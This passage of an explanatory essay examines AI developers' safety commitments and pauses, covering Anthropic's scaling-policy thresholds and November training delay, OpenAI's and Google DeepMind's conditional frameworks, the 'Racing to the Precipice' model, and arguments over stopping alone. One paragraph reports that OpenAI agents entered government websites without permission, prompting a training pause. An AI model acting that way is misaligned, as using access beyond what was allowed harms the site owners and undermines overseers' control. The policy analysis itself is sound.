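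The threshold for a highly capable model has also changed. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, probably because of AI's own contribution to research. If models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would improve 81-fold at double the rate, because two years' progress would happen in one. In July Anthropic specified that the threshold is not met if AI is speeding up research but overall progress is steady because other sources of growth have slowed. This is a sensible way to identify runaway progress, but AI could take over much of the company's research without the threshold being met.

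On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because one judgement is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Twenty days later Amodei announced the delay in pretraining. The appendix does not seem to have required this, since Anthropic was neither clearly alone in the lead nor surrounded by safe competitors. If so, the company voluntarily paused part of its work in November, although in February it had given up its unconditional promise to pause.

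Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable. The November delay only partly meets this objection. A promise is most useful when the company would rather not keep it, and a delay the chief executive chose is little evidence of what he would do if delaying were more expensive.

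OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their promises depend on what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. But if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment, and it would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. The original framework of December 2023 had no such provision.

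Under Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, if a model approached a dangerous level of capability before precautions were ready, the company would put development or release on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that level without them. The February 2025 version described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and added that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

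OpenAI has nonetheless stopped some work while its competitors carried on. After its partial training pause in August, it paused training of its most advanced models again in late September, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Both pauses followed actual incidents, so they were closer to the Tylenol withdrawal than Anthropic's was, although nobody had died.

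### Theories of restraint and racing

Economic theory gives reasons both to expect restraint from AI developers and to doubt it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes three forces that can make safety profitable: customers prefer safe products, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators punish companies that fall below a standard. In 1982, customers and the threat of lawsuits pushed Johnson & Johnson towards a withdrawal.

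Pressure from customers and courts is weaker for the dangers that worry AI developers most. Customers can tell whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would behave badly with more power, and most victims of a large cyberattack would not be customers. Courts cannot collect more than a company has. If a botnet did $500 billion of damage, a developer with $200 billion could pay less than half, so even a perfectly functioning court would leave the company with too little reason to prevent the attack. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability is necessary but not sufficient.

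Askell and her colleagues concluded that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety even if all of them would prefer a safer industry. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, share the benefits of cooperating and the harms of failing to, and lose little if another company breaks the agreement. Outside evaluators could help build trust, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can verify that its competitors have slowed down too.

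Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled competition between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much teams dislike a competitor winning.

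Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − d, which is therefore the most it can expect to gain from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will cut its own precautions to overtake the leader if

s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e

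If d is the size of the lead and e is how much the teams mind losing, the leader can choose a safety level of up to d/e, capped at 1, before the follower tries to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.4, the leader can choose 0.5, and the chance falls to 50%. If the teams are level, neither can take any precautions without risking being overtaken.

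The numbers are not forecasts. Real developers can slow down for a few weeks without losing everything, and some precautions, such as making an AI system follow instructions, also improve the product. But the model shows why a lead matters. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead is close to the leader's best strategy in the model, and the promise lapses at the point where, in the model, restraint fails.

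Johnson & Johnson was not in a race of this kind. Withdrawing its capsules protected the people who would have taken them, whatever the makers of Anacin did. A developer that withdraws a harmful chatbot protects its users in much the same way. But if it stops developing a dangerous model and a competitor builds an equally dangerous one a few months later, the halt has only delayed the harm.

### The argument over stopping alone

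Anthropic's case against stopping alone rests on this difference. It argues in its policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the rest of the industry. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that stopping would deprive people of great benefits. He also thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believes researchers could learn a great deal from current models.

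The argument has some force against an indefinite halt by a single company. But it assumes that this company is more careful than the competitors that would overtake it, and every developer can believe this about itself. If they all do, they all keep going. The argument also does not justify keeping a harmful product on sale, because withdrawing the product protects its users at once.

It does not rule out short delays either. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Anthropic evidently considered this acceptable, although Amodei called the delay a significant concession.

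Lifland and his colleagues doubt that Anthropic's postponement of one training run will achieve much. The company's research continued, so the run will probably benefit from whatever its researchers discover in the meantime. Using their forecasting model, they estimate a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which they think is slightly too low. They prefer another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model to help build the next one. They estimate that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the whole industry would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. These estimates depend on a speculative model and have wide ranges.

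They also reject Amodei's view that a pause is undesirable. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This plan is for a country and does not settle whether one company should stop while its American competitors continue.

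In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mowshowitz criticises Amodei's claim that a careful company at the front can raise everyone's standards, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to copy its speed as well as its precautions, and he considers those precautions badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company in second place can still influence others, though less strongly. This weakens the case for staying in front, since a company that slowed down a little would keep some of its influence and speed up the field less.

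Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors, Siddiqui reported. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of development, but warns that some useful agreements would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally stops rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products. In October 1982, the drug makers' trade association could recommend a packaging standard because the FDA was about to make it a rule.
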